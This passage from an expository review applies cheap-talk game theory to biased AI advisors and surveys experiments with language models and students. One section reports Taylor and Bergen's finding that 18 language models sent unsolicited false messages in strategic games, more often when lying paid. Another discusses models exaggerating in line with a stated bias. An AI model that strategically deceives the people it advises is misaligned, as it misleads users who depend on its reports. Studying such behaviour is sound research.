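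Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain why the models did not play the equilibrium. When asked outside the game which action each side would prefer, the reasoning models answered correctly 41 times out of 45, and the other models 39 times out of 60. In a further set of prompts, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated one of the correct intervals in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20 to 64%. The four models without built-in reasoning almost never did.

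A model could do this either by working out the boundaries or by recalling the formula, which is standard and probably in its training data. To help distinguish these, the researchers asked for two more intervals than the bias allows. In 9 to 35% of its messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. The other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 tended to accept the false number and reply with labels such as "Interval 9". This suggests that Gemini was doing at least some checking of its own, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.5 was doing when it had the right number.

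### How a decoding error hid this ability

Hasani Balyani and colleagues at first reached a different conclusion about the prompts that gave the number of intervals. Their decoder, a program that stood in for the user, took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line to estimate the state from it. This works well if every message is a plain figure such as "0.42".

Once the prompt mentioned intervals, though, the same model might reply "Interval 7", give the interval from 0.51 to 0.74, or send a single number. The decoder read "Interval 7" as 7.0 and the interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, and treated both as points on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program reported only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When each kind of message was decoded by its own rule, the score rose to 0.54,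 close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

A second mistake made the error harder to notice. The procedure for counting intervals penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never find more than two, even in perfect data. The researchers corrected it and added a check that uses no fitted decoder. The check extracts the interval from the text of each message and tests whether it belongs to the equilibrium and contains the true state. The percentages for correct intervals come from this check.

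The main result also depends on the choice of decoder. An alternative decoder used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. It could not recover the value of a written figure, so it made the models' nearly complete reports look like babbling.

### Why this is not evidence of honesty

Reporting the state plus the bias is not truthful. It scores well on information only because the decoder had learned the bias from many of the models' messages paired with the true states, and could subtract it.

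An advisor gains nothing by being vague with such a user. With b = 0.12, switching from full revelation to the two-interval equilibrium would raise the advisor's loss from 0.0144 to 0.0496. Because the decoder is fitted to whatever pattern the advisor adopts, it is much as if the advisor could commit to a rule for what to say, and Goltsman and colleagues showed that no such rule serves the advisor better than telling the truth. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models the number of intervals, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A completely selfish advisor would therefore have had good reason to be as informative as these models were.

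The 1982 argument starts with a user who has learned to subtract the advisor's bias, which gives the advisor a reason to exaggerate further. The models never had to respond to such a user, because the prompts did not describe how the user would interpret the message and the models received no feedback. The test therefore can't show whether the models would exaggerate more, or become vague, once users discounted their messages.

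The bias was also just a number in the prompt. A model that adds 0.12 because its instructions mention 0.12 may behave quite differently from one rewarded during training for selling cloud computing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do if vagueness were to their advantage.

### Games in which a false message pays

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 language models in games where a player could gain by misleading the other. In the main game, Matching Pennies, each player chooses A or B. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model made its choice and then wrote a message to the other player, who had yet to choose. Taylor and Bergen never asked the model to deceive, and they counted how often it announced one option after choosing the other.

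They compared this game with four variations, running each version 144 times per model.

| Variation | Reason to expect fewer false messages | Models with significantly fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every payoff is zero | there is nothing to gain | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | the message comes too late to matter | 11 of 18 |
| Stag Hunt, in which both players can do best by cooperating | there is less reason to mislead | 4 of 18 |
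| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | the model may follow the reminder | 8 of 18 |

All 18 models sent some false messages, and many sent more when these could be useful. The weak result for Stag Hunt may also have a strategic explanation, because models often announced the cooperative option but chose the safe one, which protects them if the other player doesn't cooperate.

Models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to adjust their honesty more to the situation, although not every comparison was statistically significant. Qwen and Mistral models with additional reasoning training also misled more in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions. Size alone did not explain the pattern, since the rate of misleading did not rise steadily with size within the Gemma 3 family. The moral reminder stopped GPT-4 Turbo from sending false messages, but Llama 3 70B kept sending them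 at a fairly high rate.

The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50%. At exactly that rate, the other player learns nothing from the announcement, which is what the theory predicts when interests are completely opposed. A model that lies less often gives its opponent useful information. So although the models' messages responded to incentives, most of the models overcommunicated in much the same sense as Cai and Wang's students.

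This evidence applies only indirectly to a slightly biased advisor. The models announced their own choices, whereas an advisor reports a fact that the user needs. The players' interests in Matching Pennies are also completely opposed, so the game can't show how much information would get through if their interests differed only a little.

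## Two advisors on one question, 1989 to 2001

A firm that doubts its cloud advisor can put the same question to an AI system from another company. If that company sells on-premises servers, its system will be biased toward too little cloud spending, and the two advisors will have opposing biases. If the company also sells cloud computing, they will have like biases. Neither advisor would reveal the exact share if the firm asked it alone. But both know the share, so an advisor that distorts its answer risks contradicting the other.

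Political scientists first worked out this idea for the US Congress, where committees advise on bills in which their own members have a stake. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee* (1989), by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, models two committee members who both know what policy would suit the House. One wants a policy higher than that, and the other wants one lower by the same amount. They make their recommendations at the same time, and the House can then adopt any policy it likes, which Congress calls an open rule.

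*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) restates this as a uniform-quadratic model, so it applies directly to the cloud example. Suppose the cloud seller's system has a bias of 0.1 and the server seller's has a bias of −0.1. The firm spends the share they report if their reports agree, and otherwise ignores both and spends 0.5.

When the right share is 0.20, the cloud advisor wants 0.30. Agreeing with an honest rival gets it 0.20, which is 0.10 too low, and disagreeing gets it 0.50, which is 0.20 too high, so it agrees. When the right share is 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.50 than to 0.35, so it disagrees. The server advisor has the same incentive to disagree when the right share is just above the middle of the range. The firm therefore learns the right share when it is below 0.30 or above 0.70, and spends 0.50 whenever it is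 in between.

For other biases up to 1/4, the uninformative stretch in the middle has width 4b and the firm's loss is 16b³/3. At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.0053, about a sixth of the 0.0308 the firm would lose with one advisor.

The firm can do better still if its response to a disagreement depends on what the two advisors said. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) showed that full revelation is then possible. Suppose the cloud advisor reports 0.50 and the server advisor 0.45. If only one of them lied, the right share is one of those two numbers, but the firm can't tell which. It can respond by choosing 0.65. If the right share is 0.45, the cloud advisor lied. It wanted 0.55, and 0.65 is as far from that as the 0.45 it would have got by telling the truth. If the right share is 0.50, the server advisor lied. It wanted 0.40, and 0.65 is much further from that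 than 0.50 is. Neither advisor gains by lying in this case, and for biases up to 1/4 the firm can find a suitable response to every pair of conflicting reports.

A real firm is unlikely to behave like this. To justify spending 0.65, it would have to conclude that the right share is well above the figure given by an advisor known to exaggerate. The definition of equilibrium allows that conclusion only because the advisors never disagree in equilibrium, so the firm never observes anything that could contradict it.

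### Acting on the lower report

The user can apply a much simpler rule when two advisors are biased in the same direction. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by the same two economists, considers experts who know the state exactly and may be biased in the same direction or in opposite directions. If both are biased upward and report at the same time, the user can act on the lower report.

Suppose both AI systems come from cloud sellers, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, and the right share is 0.30. If both report 0.30, the firm spends 0.30.

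- If the first advisor raises its report to 0.33, the lower report is still 0.30 and nothing changes.
- If it cuts its report to 0.28, the firm spends 0.28, which is further from the 0.325 it wants.
- The second advisor wants about 0.41. Raising its report has no effect either, and cutting it moves spending the wrong way.

Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, and the firm learns the exact share. This holds however large the biases are, even if each advisor alone would convey nothing. The firm only needs to know that both biases are upward. Its belief after a disagreement is also reasonable this time. Neither advisor has a reason to understate the share, so it makes sense to trust the lower report.

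The rule is weak because the advisors gain nothing from honesty. If the other advisor tells the truth, any exaggeration does exactly as well as honesty, and if the other might exaggerate, it is better to exaggerate too. An advisor that always reports its own favourite share never does worse than an honest one under this rule, and sometimes does better. If both advisors did that, the firm would always spend 1/40 too much, and correcting for this would start the same cycle of exaggerating and discounting as with a single advisor.

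So the lower-report rule supports an equilibrium with full revelation, but it does not give a strong reason to expect the advisors to play it. This result also assumes that the advisors do not make mistakes or collude. Later work examines these assumptions.

### When the second advisor hears the first

Now suppose the first advisor answers publicly and the second reads that answer before giving its own, as would happen if the firm pasted one system's recommendation into its prompt to the other. Krishna and Morgan prove that full revelation is then impossible, whether the advisors' biases are alike or opposed.

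When both advisors are biased in the same direction, the first can exaggerate slightly and count on the second to go along. Suppose the firm with the two cloud advisors always spends the right share. When that share is 0.30, the first advisor can send the message it would normally send if the share were 0.32.

If the true share were 0.32, the second advisor would want about 0.43 but would give the reply that leads to 0.32. So no other reply open to it can lead to anything between 0.32 and about 0.54, or it would give that one instead. At a true share of 0.30 it wants about 0.41, and 0.32 is still the closest it can get. It therefore gives the same reply and the firm spends 0.32, which suits the first advisor better than 0.30, so the supposed equilibrium breaks down.

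When two advisors have opposing biases, the second wants to expose the first's exaggerations, but the firm must reward it for doing so without also rewarding false accusations. Suppose the cloud advisor speaks first with a bias of 0.1, and the server advisor has a bias of −0.1. If the cloud advisor truthfully reports 0.50, the server advisor wants 0.40. It would falsely object if that could bring spending to any figure between 0.30 and 0.50, so an objection has to bring spending down to 0.30 or less. If the cloud advisor truthfully reports 0.12, an objection would have to bring spending down to −0.08, which is impossible. The cloud advisor can therefore report 0.12 when the true share is 0.10 without being stopped.

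### A second opinion with the same bias

When advisors biased in the same direction speak in turn, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. With one advisor, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. With two, the difference must still be at least four times the smaller bias. If it were less, both advisors would prefer the higher action in states just below the boundary, so the first could misreport those states and the second would not correct the report.

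With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the less biased advisor alone gives the firm four intervals and a loss of 0.0083. The firm can do much worse if it relies on both advisors. In one equilibrium, the more biased advisor first says whether the right share is above or below 0.34. If it is below, the other advisor says which of three intervals contains it, with boundaries at about 0.014 and 0.128. This also gives four intervals, but the top one covers 66% of the range instead of 40%, because the more biased advisor sets its lower end. The loss is 0.0247, about three times as high.

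A firm with systems from two cloud sellers should therefore listen only to the less biased system if the two must speak in turn. If the firm can question them separately, it may get the whole truth.

### A second opinion with the opposite bias

Two advisors with opposing biases are useful even when they speak one after the other, because the cloud advisor is believable when it says the right share is low, and the server advisor is believable when it says the share is high.

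Suppose the biases are 1/12 and −1/12. One advisor alone can tell the firm which of two intervals the share is in, and the firm's loss is then 0.028. With both, the cloud advisor can first say whether the share is below 2/9. If it isn't, the server advisor says whether it is above 7/9. The firm spends 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9 accordingly, and its loss falls to 0.016 without either advisor needing to check the other.

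Krishna and Morgan also construct an equilibrium in which the advisors reveal far more and the firm ignores self-serving advice. The second advisor's recommendation counts as self-serving if that advisor would want the firm to follow it even if the first advisor had told the truth.

Suppose the biases are again 0.1 and −0.1, but the server advisor speaks first and says 0.30. If that is true, the cloud advisor wants 0.40, so it would prefer any figure between 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.30. The firm ignores a recommendation from the cloud advisor in that range and spends 0.30, but it follows any other recommendation, such as 0.50.

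If the right share really is 0.30, the cloud advisor gains nothing by recommending 0.50, since 0.30 and 0.50 are equally far from what it wants. But if the right share is 0.34, the cloud advisor wants 0.44, which is closer to 0.50 than to 0.30, so it recommends 0.50 and the firm follows. The server advisor wanted 0.24 and would have done much better by truthfully reporting 0.34. Understating the share further doesn't help, because the cloud advisor can then get exactly the share it wants. The server advisor also gains nothing by overstating the share, which could only raise spending.

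This rule must leave room for an objection 2b above the first advisor's figure, where b is the second advisor's bias, so it can reveal only shares below 1 − 2b. When the share is higher, the first advisor says only that it is, and the firm spends 1 − b. At b = 0.1, the firm learns every share below 0.80, and its loss is 0.0007. At b = 1/12, the loss is 0.0004, compared with 0.016 in the simpler equilibrium.

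The size of the *first* advisor's bias doesn't matter here, because that advisor never gets a lower share by lying, however much lower it would like spending to be. A firm with a moderately biased cloud advisor could thus learn more by adding an extreme server seller than by adding a second cloud seller less biased than the existing one, provided that the server seller speaks first.

If both advisors are extremists, with biases of at least 1/2 in opposite directions, they convey nothing. A cloud advisor this biased prefers every share above the right one, up to 1, to the right share. After the server advisor has spoken, any higher recommendation is therefore self-serving, and the firm can't accept it. The server advisor can then understate the share without being corrected. But if just one of the biases is below 1/2, that advisor can speak second and the two convey some information. For example,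 an advisor with a bias of 0.4 conveys nothing alone, and the firm's loss is 0.083. If an opposing advisor speaks first, the firm learns every share below 0.20, and its loss is 0.043.

This requires much more of the firm than the lower-report rule does. The firm has to know the second advisor's bias precisely, because an honest first report leaves that advisor exactly indifferent between accepting and objecting. If the cloud advisor's bias is 0.12 and the firm thinks it is 0.10, the cloud advisor will object to every honest report and get 0.20 more spending than is right.

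### Letting the first advisor reply

Krishna and Morgan find that adding a third turn, in which the first advisor answers the second, lets two opposing advisors reveal everything if the sizes of their biases add up to at most 1/2.

The condition comes from the room each objection needs. Suppose the server advisor first says whether the right share is above or below some cutoff. If it is below, the server advisor also names the share, and the cloud advisor may object that the figure is too low. If it is above, the cloud advisor names the share, and the server advisor uses its second turn to object if the figure is too high. An objection to a low figure needs space above the figure equal to twice the size of the cloud advisor's bias, and an objection to a high figure needs space below it equal to twice the size of the server advisor's. A single cutoff can leave room for both objections only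 if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than 1/2. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, any cutoff from 0.2 to 0.8 works.

When both advisors are biased in the same direction, allowing rebuttal never leads them to reveal everything they know. If the first advisor exaggerates slightly, the second is pleased, and giving the first another turn still leaves no one with a reason to object.

The table gives the firm's loss when both biases are 0.1 in size. One advisor alone would leave it with a loss of 0.0308.

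| How the advisors speak | Like biases | Opposing biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the same time | 0 | 0, or 0.0053 if the firm spends 0.5 after any disagreement |
| In turn | 0.0308 | 0.0007 |
| In turn, with a rebuttal | more than 0 | 0 |

Consulting the advisors in turn is sometimes better than asking both at once. *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith 1993) had found this for a House that refers a bill to two committees. The advisors in that model are imperfectly informed and there are only two possible states, so two honest advisors can disagree. The House therefore can't treat a disagreement as proof that someone has lied, which is what makes simultaneous reports so powerful in the other models.

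### Two advisors in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues tested the 1989 model on students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the main experiment, 320 of them played 30 rounds each, with new partners every round. The state was a number from 0 to 100, and the two advisors were biased in opposite directions, by 10 or by 20. Each advisor sent the user a number without seeing the other advisor's number. Other groups played the same game with one advisor. The table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 1.

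| User's loss | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One advisor, most informative equilibrium | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| One advisor, observed | 0.0134 | 0.0383 |
| Two advisors, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two advisors, full revelation | 0 | 0 |
| Two advisors, observed | 0.0094 | 0.0307 |

Two advisors did not come close to revealing everything. The user's loss also rose significantly with the bias, as it does in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium but not under full revelation.

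The second advisor helped less than either theory predicts. It reduced the average loss by 30% at the smaller bias and 20% at the larger one, but neither reduction was statistically significant. One reason is that single advisors overcommunicated, as in Cai and Wang's experiment, which left less for a second advisor to add.

The second advisor may still have helped. Players in the same session influence one another, so each comparison rested on only four independent groups per side, too few to detect a modest effect. In a repeat of the experiment with fixed partners, the second advisor cut the loss from 0.0111 to 0.0046 at the smaller bias, which was statistically significant, and from 0.0501 to 0.0285 at the larger one, which was not. Two advisors did better than one in all four comparisons.

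The advisors exaggerated greatly. The right number lay between the two reports in more than 95% of cases, but the reports were on average 48 points apart when the biases were 10 and 75 points apart when they were 20. If each advisor had asked for its own favourite action, the gaps would have been at most 20 and 40. Many advisors reported a number at the end of the scale. With a bias of 20, some advisors who wanted a higher action reported 100 when the state was only a little above 20.

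Users mostly chose something near the average of the two reports. That works fairly well unless both advisors report the extremes, in which case the average is 50 whatever the state is. With biases of 20, users chose almost exactly 50 in 10.7% of rounds, although the state was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of them. They made such choices significantly more often than users with one advisor did.

Battaglini and colleagues call this a "confusion effect". They think users who face two conflicting recommendations tend to ignore both, as Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed the House would. But a user who carefully averages 0 and 100 also chooses 50, and may be right to, since those two reports give very little information about the state. The choice of 50 alone can't show whether the user was confused or the advisors had stopped being informative.

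The users' behaviour helps to explain why full revelation failed. Full revelation requires the user to respond to each disagreement so that neither advisor gains from causing it. In the experiment, users' responses met this condition in only about half of the states. Averaging the two reports rewards exaggeration, because an advisor who raises a report by 10 points raises the action by about 5.

The experiment did not include advisors biased in the same direction or advisors who spoke in turn, so it did not test the lower-report rule, which is far easier to follow.

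It did test another of Gilligan and Krehbiel's proposals, restricting the user's choice. Under a closed rule, the user must either accept one advisor's proposal or keep a fixed default, here 50, and the second advisor can only comment. Gilligan and Krehbiel argued that this draws out more information but also tilts decisions towards the advisor who makes the proposal. Decisions did tilt as predicted, and with a bias of 10, users ended up with the proposer's favourite action in about 60% of rounds. But information did not improve significantly, and the user's average loss (0.0131 and 0.0368 at the two biases) was higher than under the open rule in both cases.

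## Questions with several dimensions, 2002 to 2015

Suppose the firm has to decide what share of its budget to spend on security software as well as on cloud computing. The state is then a pair of numbers, such as 0.30 for cloud computing and 0.20 for security, and the firm's loss is the sum of the squared errors in the two numbers. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that two advisors who both know such a state can almost always reveal all of it, however large their biases are.

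In the easiest case, one advisor comes from a cloud seller and the other from a security company. Each wants 0.2 more spending on what its own company sells than is right, but agrees with the firm about the other category. The firm can ask each advisor only about the category its company doesn't sell. Suppose the right shares are 0.30 for cloud computing and 0.20 for security. The security advisor's answer fixes cloud spending at 0.30, so the cloud advisor can change only security spending, where it also wants 0.20.

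Lobbies tend to do the reverse. An earlier draft of the paper, Battaglini (1999), opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, while their opponents talked about jobs. In this equilibrium, the House would have listened to the supporters about jobs and to the opponents about health and the environment.

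### Biases at an angle

The same idea works when neither advisor is neutral about either item. On a graph with cloud spending along the bottom and security spending up the side, the right plan is a point, and each advisor's favourite plan is that point plus a fixed arrow, the advisor's bias. A line through the right plan at right angles to an advisor's arrow comes closest to the advisor's favourite at the right plan. By Pythagoras, moving a distance t along the line from the right plan adds t² to the advisor's loss, however long the arrow is. An advisor that can move the outcome only along this line will therefore tell the truth.

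The firm has to combine the reports so that each advisor controls movement only along its own line. Suppose the security company's software runs in the cloud, so its advisor wants 0.1 more of each item. The cloud advisor still wants 0.2 more cloud spending and nothing else.

The cloud advisor's arrow is horizontal, so its line is vertical, and the advisor may change security spending but not cloud spending. The security advisor's arrow points up and to the right, so its line slopes down, and each extra point for cloud computing along that line means one less for security. The firm therefore asks the cloud advisor for the total of the two shares and the security advisor for the cloud share. It gives cloud computing the share the security advisor reports and spends the rest of the total on security.

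The table shows what happens when the right shares are 0.30 for cloud computing and 0.20 for security.

| Cloud advisor's total | Security advisor's cloud share | Firm spends (cloud, security) | Cloud advisor's loss | Security advisor's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.30 (true) | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 (true) | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.35 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
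| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |

The firm can trust the security advisor on the cloud share, even though that advisor wants more cloud spending, because any extra share it claims for cloud comes out of security. In general, the firm asks each advisor how far the state lies in the direction of the *other* advisor's bias.

This fails if the two arrows are parallel. If both advisors disagree with the firm only about cloud spending, their lines are both vertical. The firm can then trust either of them about security but neither about cloud spending, so it still has to ask two biased advisors for a single number.

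In theory, any angle between the arrows is enough, however small. Suppose the second advisor wants 0.10 more cloud spending and 0.01 more security spending. The firm asks the first advisor for the security share plus ten times the cloud share, then subtracts ten times the second advisor's reported cloud share. But an error of 0.01 in the second advisor's report would change security spending by 0.10, so the method is fragile when the biases are nearly parallel.

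If any pair of numbers could be the right plan, this equilibrium has several advantages over those for a single number. Each advisor strictly prefers to tell the truth, whereas under the lower-report rule an advisor could exaggerate without doing worse. Every pair of reports is consistent with some possible state, so the firm never has to interpret a contradiction. The firm needs to know the direction of each advisor's bias but not its size. Battaglini used this result to defend the theory that congressional committees exist to inform the House. Critics had pointed out that many committees hold unusually extreme views, which makes them poor advisors in the one-number models.

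The last row of the table shows that both advisors would gain by lying together. But if the security advisor said 0.40, the cloud advisor would do better by reporting a total of 0.60 instead of the agreed 0.65. With squared losses, honest reports are the only pair that neither advisor would want to change on its own.

Letting one advisor hear the other can undo the result. Suppose the cloud advisor speaks first and reports a total of 0.70. The security advisor's best response is to report a cloud share of 0.40, so the firm spends 0.40 and 0.30, which is what the security advisor wants. The cloud advisor's loss falls from 0.040 to 0.020. Battaglini shows that this cannot happen if the biases are at right angles, because the second advisor's best report then doesn't depend on the first's.

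### When reports point to an impossible state

Budget shares can't be negative or add up to more than 1. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, studied how such limits affect Battaglini's result.

In the earlier example, the two advisors' biases are at right angles. If the security advisor says that cloud computing needs 0.60 and the cloud advisor says that security needs 0.70, at least one has lied, but the firm can't tell which. The firm's reaction matters even if these reports never occur together in equilibrium, because an advisor who is considering a lie will take that reaction into account.

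In this case the firm can solve the problem simply by spending nothing on either item whenever the reports don't fit the budget, because neither advisor then gains by causing the conflict, however large its bias. Scaling both figures down until they fit also works here, because an inflated figure for security then reduces cloud spending as well.

Ambrus and Takahashi found the exact condition for full revelation with any set of possible states. Suppose advisor A reports one state, P, and advisor B reports another, Q. Either Q is true and A lied, or P is true and B lied. The firm needs a plan that A likes no better than the right plan for Q if Q is true, and that B likes no better than the right plan for P if P is true. Full revelation is possible if and only if such a plan exists for every pair P and Q. On the graph, the plans an advisor prefers to the right one fill a disc centred on its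 favourite plan, with the right plan on the edge. So A's disc for Q and B's disc for P must never together cover all the plans the firm could reasonably choose.

As the biases grow, the discs look more like half-planes. Full revelation is then possible however large the biases are only if some possible state is lowest in the direction of both biases, so that the firm can use it as a punishment. In the budget example, spending nothing on either item is such a state.

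Other cases have no such state. Suppose the firm sets a cloud share for each of two projects with separate budgets, so the possible states fill a square. Advisor A wants a cloud share 0.6 higher than the firm wants in both projects. Advisor B wants a share 0.1 lower in the first project and agrees with the firm about the second.

If the right shares are 0 and 0, A prefers every other plan in the square to the right one. So if B reports 0 and 0 and A reports anything else, the firm must spend nothing, or A would have a reason to lie when the right shares are 0 and 0. But if the right shares are 0.1 and 0 and A reports them truthfully, B can report 0 and 0 and the firm will spend nothing, which is exactly what B wants. Full revelation is therefore impossible, and it would still be impossible if B's bias were much smaller. Without the limits on spending, the same two advisors could have revealed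 everything.

When full revelation fails, the firm makes errors across a whole region of states, not just at a few exact points. There are two regions such that, in any equilibrium, the firm's action is off by more than some fixed amount throughout at least one of them.

Full revelation is always possible if the biases are small enough that their sizes add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two possible states, or about 0.71 for the square. But the firm may have to respond strangely to a disagreement, as in the one-number case. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also required that two nearly identical reports lead to nearly the same action as identical ones. If the set of possible states has a smooth edge, like a disc, this requirement rules out full revelation whenever the biases point in different directions, however small they are. Under mild conditions, some information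 still gets through however large the biases are, provided they are not exactly opposed.

### An experiment with four states

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea on 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and the user chose one of the four combinations. In most states, the correct choice earned the user 50 points and each advisor 20, while each advisor would have earned 50 from a different choice. With these payoffs, if one advisor revealed up or down, the other did best to reveal left or right, and vice versa.

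The students played eight versions of the game, with four sessions of 50 rounds for each version and new random groupings every round. The table gives results for the last 30 rounds. A user choosing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Version of the game | User right with one advisor | User right with two advisors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version, two-part messages | 39% | 48% |
| Each advisor's favourite choice always matches the right one on its own part | 45% | 73% |
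| Main version, but each advisor may speak only about its own part | – | 84% |

In both versions with a one-advisor control, every two-advisor session did better than every one-advisor session. But in the main version, users were still wrong about half the time. When an advisor's favourite choice was wrong on both parts, the advisor often recommended it anyway, and users did not reliably ignore the half of the message they had no reason to trust. Restricting what the advisors could say removed this problem. A firm that wants to use Battaglini's method should probably ask each advisor one narrow question instead of asking for a complete plan.

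Lai and colleagues then removed the state "right, down" from the restricted version, so that one pair of messages described an impossible state. To deter lying, users would have had to respond to that pair with "left, up" at least 80% of the time. That response contradicted both advisors, and users chose it only 21% of the time. They usually believed one of the advisors instead. An advisor that lied therefore got its favourite choice if the user believed it, and usually lost nothing if the user believed the other advisor. In the state "left, down", the first advisor's honest reports fell from 89% to 40%. The users' success rate fell from 84% to 67%, even though guessing was now easier.

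The experiment simplifies the test by building the subjects of common interest into the payoffs, whereas in Battaglini's model the firm has to work them out from the biases. Lai and colleagues also describe another experiment, by Vespa and Wilson, with a richer set of states arranged on circles. Full revelation was achievable there too, but advisors usually exaggerated and revealed only part of what they knew.

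### When one answer gives away another

Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, pointed out that news about one dimension often contains news about another. A firm with only the cloud advisor may therefore have difficulty learning even the right security share, although it and the advisor agree on that share.

If all ways of dividing the budget between cloud computing, security and everything else are equally likely to be right, a firm that learns the security share will expect cloud computing to need half of what remains. When the right shares are 0.40 for cloud computing and 0.20 for security, an honest report leads the firm to spend those amounts. But if the advisor gives the security share as 0.12, the firm raises cloud spending to 0.44. For an advisor with a bias of 0.2 toward cloud computing, this reduces its loss from 0.040 to 0.032.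 The advisor therefore gains by understating the need for security, even though it agrees with the firm about how much to spend on security.

As the bias grows, the advisor cares more about how its message affects cloud spending. Two messages can then both be credible only if they give the firm almost the same estimate of the cloud share. In this example, a lower security share always suggests a higher cloud share, so no two messages can do that, and a very large bias essentially ends communication. If the two shares were unrelated, the advisor could report the security share exactly at any bias. For cases in between, Levy and Razin's supplement to the article shows that, with rare exceptions, a strongly biased advisor can lead the user to at most a fixed number of different actions. That number depends on how the dimensions are linked.

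Levy and Razin explain in an earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, that a second advisor solves the problem. If the security advisor has already told the firm the exact cloud share, nothing the cloud advisor says about security can change the firm's belief about that share. This depends on both advisors having exactly the same information. If the security advisor knew the cloud share only roughly, the firm would still infer something about it from the cloud advisor's answer, and the temptation would return.

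### Comparing instead of measuring

Even a single advisor with a very large bias can sometimes credibly compare two things. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give the example of a professor who would exaggerate the ability of any one student but can still credibly rank them, because moving one student up the ranking moves another down.

Suppose the firm sets cloud shares for two projects whose right shares are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The advisor wants each share to be 0.5 higher than is right, a bias so large that a message about one project alone would convey nothing. If the advisor says only which project needs the higher share, the firm sets that project's share at 2/3 and the other's at 1/3.

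If the right shares are 0.7 and 0.4, the advisor wants 1.2 and 0.9. Its loss is 0.61 if it ranks the projects honestly and 0.81 if it reverses the ranking. The advantage of honesty is two thirds of the difference between the right shares, and the bias cancels out. Honest ranking reduces the firm's loss from 0.083 to 0.056 per project.

A complete ranking becomes very informative as the number of projects grows, because a project's rank shows roughly where it lies in the range. For N projects of this kind, the firm's average loss per project is 1/(6(N + 1)). With 19 projects, that loss is 0.0083, the same as when the firm asks about a single project and the bias is only 1/40.

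A simple ranking is credible only if the projects look much the same beforehand and the advisor's stake in each is similar. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that small differences don't undermine the ranking's credibility, but larger ones often do. For example, if the advisor's maker earned four times as much from cloud spending on project 1 and wanted only to earn as much as possible, the advisor would always say that project 1 needed more.

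*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that even this advisor can make some credible comparison. A line through the middle of the square of possible states divides it in two, and the advisor says which side the state is on. At a given angle, one of the two messages may earn the maker more. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two sides, so the advantage moves to the other message. Since the advantage changes smoothly, it must be zero at some angle in between. If the firm interprets the messages using the line at that angle, the advisor has nothing to gain by lying.

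When project 1 matters four times as much to the advisor as project 2, the advisor should say whether project 2's right share is above 0.32 plus 0.36 times project 1's. If it says yes, the firm spends 0.44 on project 1 and 0.74 on project 2. If it says no, the firm spends 0.56 and 0.26. Four times the spending on project 1 plus the spending on project 2 is 2.5 in both cases. The firm learns a lot about project 2, where its loss falls to 0.026, but very little about project 1, where its loss is still 0.080.

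The firm has to know the ratio of the stakes. If the ratio were actually five to one, the advisor would always say no. The method also requires an advisor that wants the same thing in every state, like a salesman on commission. An advisor of the kind modeled in 1982 always cares a little about the state, however large its bias, so it is rarely exactly indifferent between the two messages. Levy and Razin conclude in a working paper that for such an advisor, informative equilibria with a very large bias exist only in exceptional cases. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply that the incentive to misreport approaches zero as the advisor's preferences approach the salesman's. How much a real advisor of this kind would reveal therefore depends on whether it would misreport for a very small gain.

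## Errors, collusion and shared biases, 2004 to 2026

Two advisors can tell a firm the whole truth about a single number only if both know it exactly and they don't coordinate their reports. Exact knowledge matters because the firm's response to a disagreement keeps each advisor honest, and the firm can justify a strange response only if honest advisors never disagree.

### Reading a disagreement when advisors make mistakes

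Battaglini proposed a test in the 1999 draft. Each advisor sees the true state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise sees a random number, without knowing which it has seen. A fully revealing equilibrium passes the test if it survives whenever ε is small enough.

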